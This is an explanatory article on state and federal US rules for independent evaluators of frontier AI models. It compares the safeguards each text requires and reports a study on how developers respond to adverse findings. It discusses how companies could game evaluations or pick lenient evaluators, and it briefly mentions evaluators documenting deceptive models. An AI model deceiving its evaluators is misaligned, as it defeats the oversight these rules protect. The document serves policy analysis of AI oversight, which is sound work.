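California has started with the evaluators instead. SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that misleads the state, fails to manage a conflict of interest or has poor cybersecurity.

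The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It also sets no schedule for assessments, and a bad one has no automatic consequence. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses if the amount is reasonable and does not depend on the result. It must send the state an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include its findings about models.

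A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A register would make it easier to identify auditors, but registration alone is not evidence that their tests are good.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a voluntary pilot. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. In California, an audit that follows a recognised standard is also relevant in a lawsuit over harm, but it does not settle the case.

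This gives companies a reason to seek an assessment without forcing them to. It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient approved evaluator, and a company that expects to fail can decline to be assessed. California could reduce the problem by requiring IVOs, as a condition of designation, to register every assessment before it begins, including those that a client later abandons.

Other states have done less. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO's methods became obsolete.

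### What Congress might require

The most demanding proposal grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive federal AI framework proposed in Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise the plan, IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST hosts, would audit frontier models every six months. The IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

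Companies would face a $1 million penalty per violation, and some in the industry objected that the audits and data-sharing requirements were too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July the draft's two sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, turned one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on July 23. The bill was still a proposal when Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the field in October, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

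The bill's strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that each would have to retain a licensed IVO for "ongoing" assessment, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as twice a year. The IVO could see the company's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and protections were adequate. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need only an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

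Under the bill, unlike the rules already in force, an evaluator's finding could lead the government to stop a model. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it. Breaking the order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day.

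But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet with a test result. A hacking test can show that a model is able to break into well-defended systems, but seldom that someone is about to use it to cause a disaster. Most bad results would therefore lead to demands for corrective action, backed by smaller penalties for breaking the bill's rules.

The ordinary standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also unusual, because a company meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe the model might cause would do $500 billion in damage. The IVO could then accept any annual probability of catastrophe below 4%. If the company persuaded it that the benefits were worth $40 billion, the limit would double to 8%. A hidden test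 protects the evidence about danger but doesn't stop a company from exaggerating the benefits.

The bill deals better with lenient evaluators. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could prove that it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the IVO a strong reason to look for faults and report them, which would partly offset the pressure to please the developer that hired it.

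The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new auditing and verification duties for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of its targets. If the bill passed, its audits would take the place of state ones, so the quality of the federal rules would matter even more.

### What the texts say about each safeguard

The table compares the American texts that set out how a test, audit or evaluator's licence would work. "Silent" means the text neither requires nor forbids the safeguard.

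| Text | Hidden tasks | Task renewal | Protocol fixed in advance | Several evaluators | Evaluator independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | The process is classified, but agencies may share assessments with developers | Agencies must "maintain" the process; silent on new tasks | Agencies set a threshold; silent on plans for each test | Silent; the NSA director consults other officials | The government does the assessment; no outside check |
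| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Silent | Silent | The developer publishes its own thresholds and may change them | Silent | The developer chooses and pays; no financial interest or payment by result |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Silent | Silent on tasks; the state must keep its criteria up to date | IVOs submit their general methods; silent on plans for each test | Silent | The assessed company may pay, but may not control the IVO or pay by result |
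| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not in the licensing rules | IVOs must plan how to keep methods current, and lose their licence if these become obsolete | The government approves each IVO's methods before licensing it | One IVO is enough; it may subcontract | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry; the developer retains it |

Officials could fill many of these gaps without new legislation. California's agency must consider existing best practice when it writes its criteria, and the International Network already asks evaluators, in its guidance, to approve their experiments before they begin. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of becoming law. Either the California agency or the Commerce Department could require IVOs to keep some tasks hidden, replace them regularly and register each test beforehand.

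The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing it helps companies show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to test models that could pose systemic risks and to have independent outside evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside testing if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Few people do this work full-time, so the second exception could excuse many companies.

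### Do developers act on bad results?

Even a well-protected test achieves little if nobody responds to the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluation findings. The researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026 and containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

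The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that concerned identifiable models or developers and could pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

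This does not show that companies ignored 86% of the warnings, because a company might fix a fault quietly or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. It may also have good reasons not to advertise a weakness. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 cases, 77 serious findings would remain without a proportionate response. Outsiders also cannot tell which findings were dealt with, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model.

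The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

Torchbearer Community, which encourages people to raise AI safety with politicians, presents its co-founder Gabriel Alfour's argument that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it. He argues that no meaningful regulation yet restricts a model because of an evaluation, and that outside testing may even do harm by giving the impression that someone is keeping companies in check. It can also leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas drug companies and aircraft manufacturers must show their products are safe before selling them.

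The argument is right about the rules in force. Illinois can fine a company for breaking the company's own framework, but not for releasing a model that did badly on an outsider's test. The administration's action against Anthropic shows that the government can sometimes restrict a model anyway, but other companies can't tell much from a single intervention about which results would lead to another.

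Evaluation can still be useful without a duty to act on the results. As Torchbearer Community also acknowledges, much of what the public knows about deceptive models and biological risks comes from outside evaluators. Customers can use these evaluators' reports when choosing a model, and lawmakers would struggle to set a sensible threshold without them.

A duty to act would also give developers more reason to game the test, because a bad result could then harm them far more than unwelcome publicity would. Lawmakers who attach serious consequences to a test should therefore require the safeguards at the same time.

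The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, modelled on those in industries such as food, energy and transport. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this might work for AI. The company would document how it had fixed a fault or why it disputed the finding, and the evaluator would test the model again, including for new problems caused by the fix. Unresolved faults would stay on the record. The retest would need fresh tasks, since the company would have seen the evidence from the first test.
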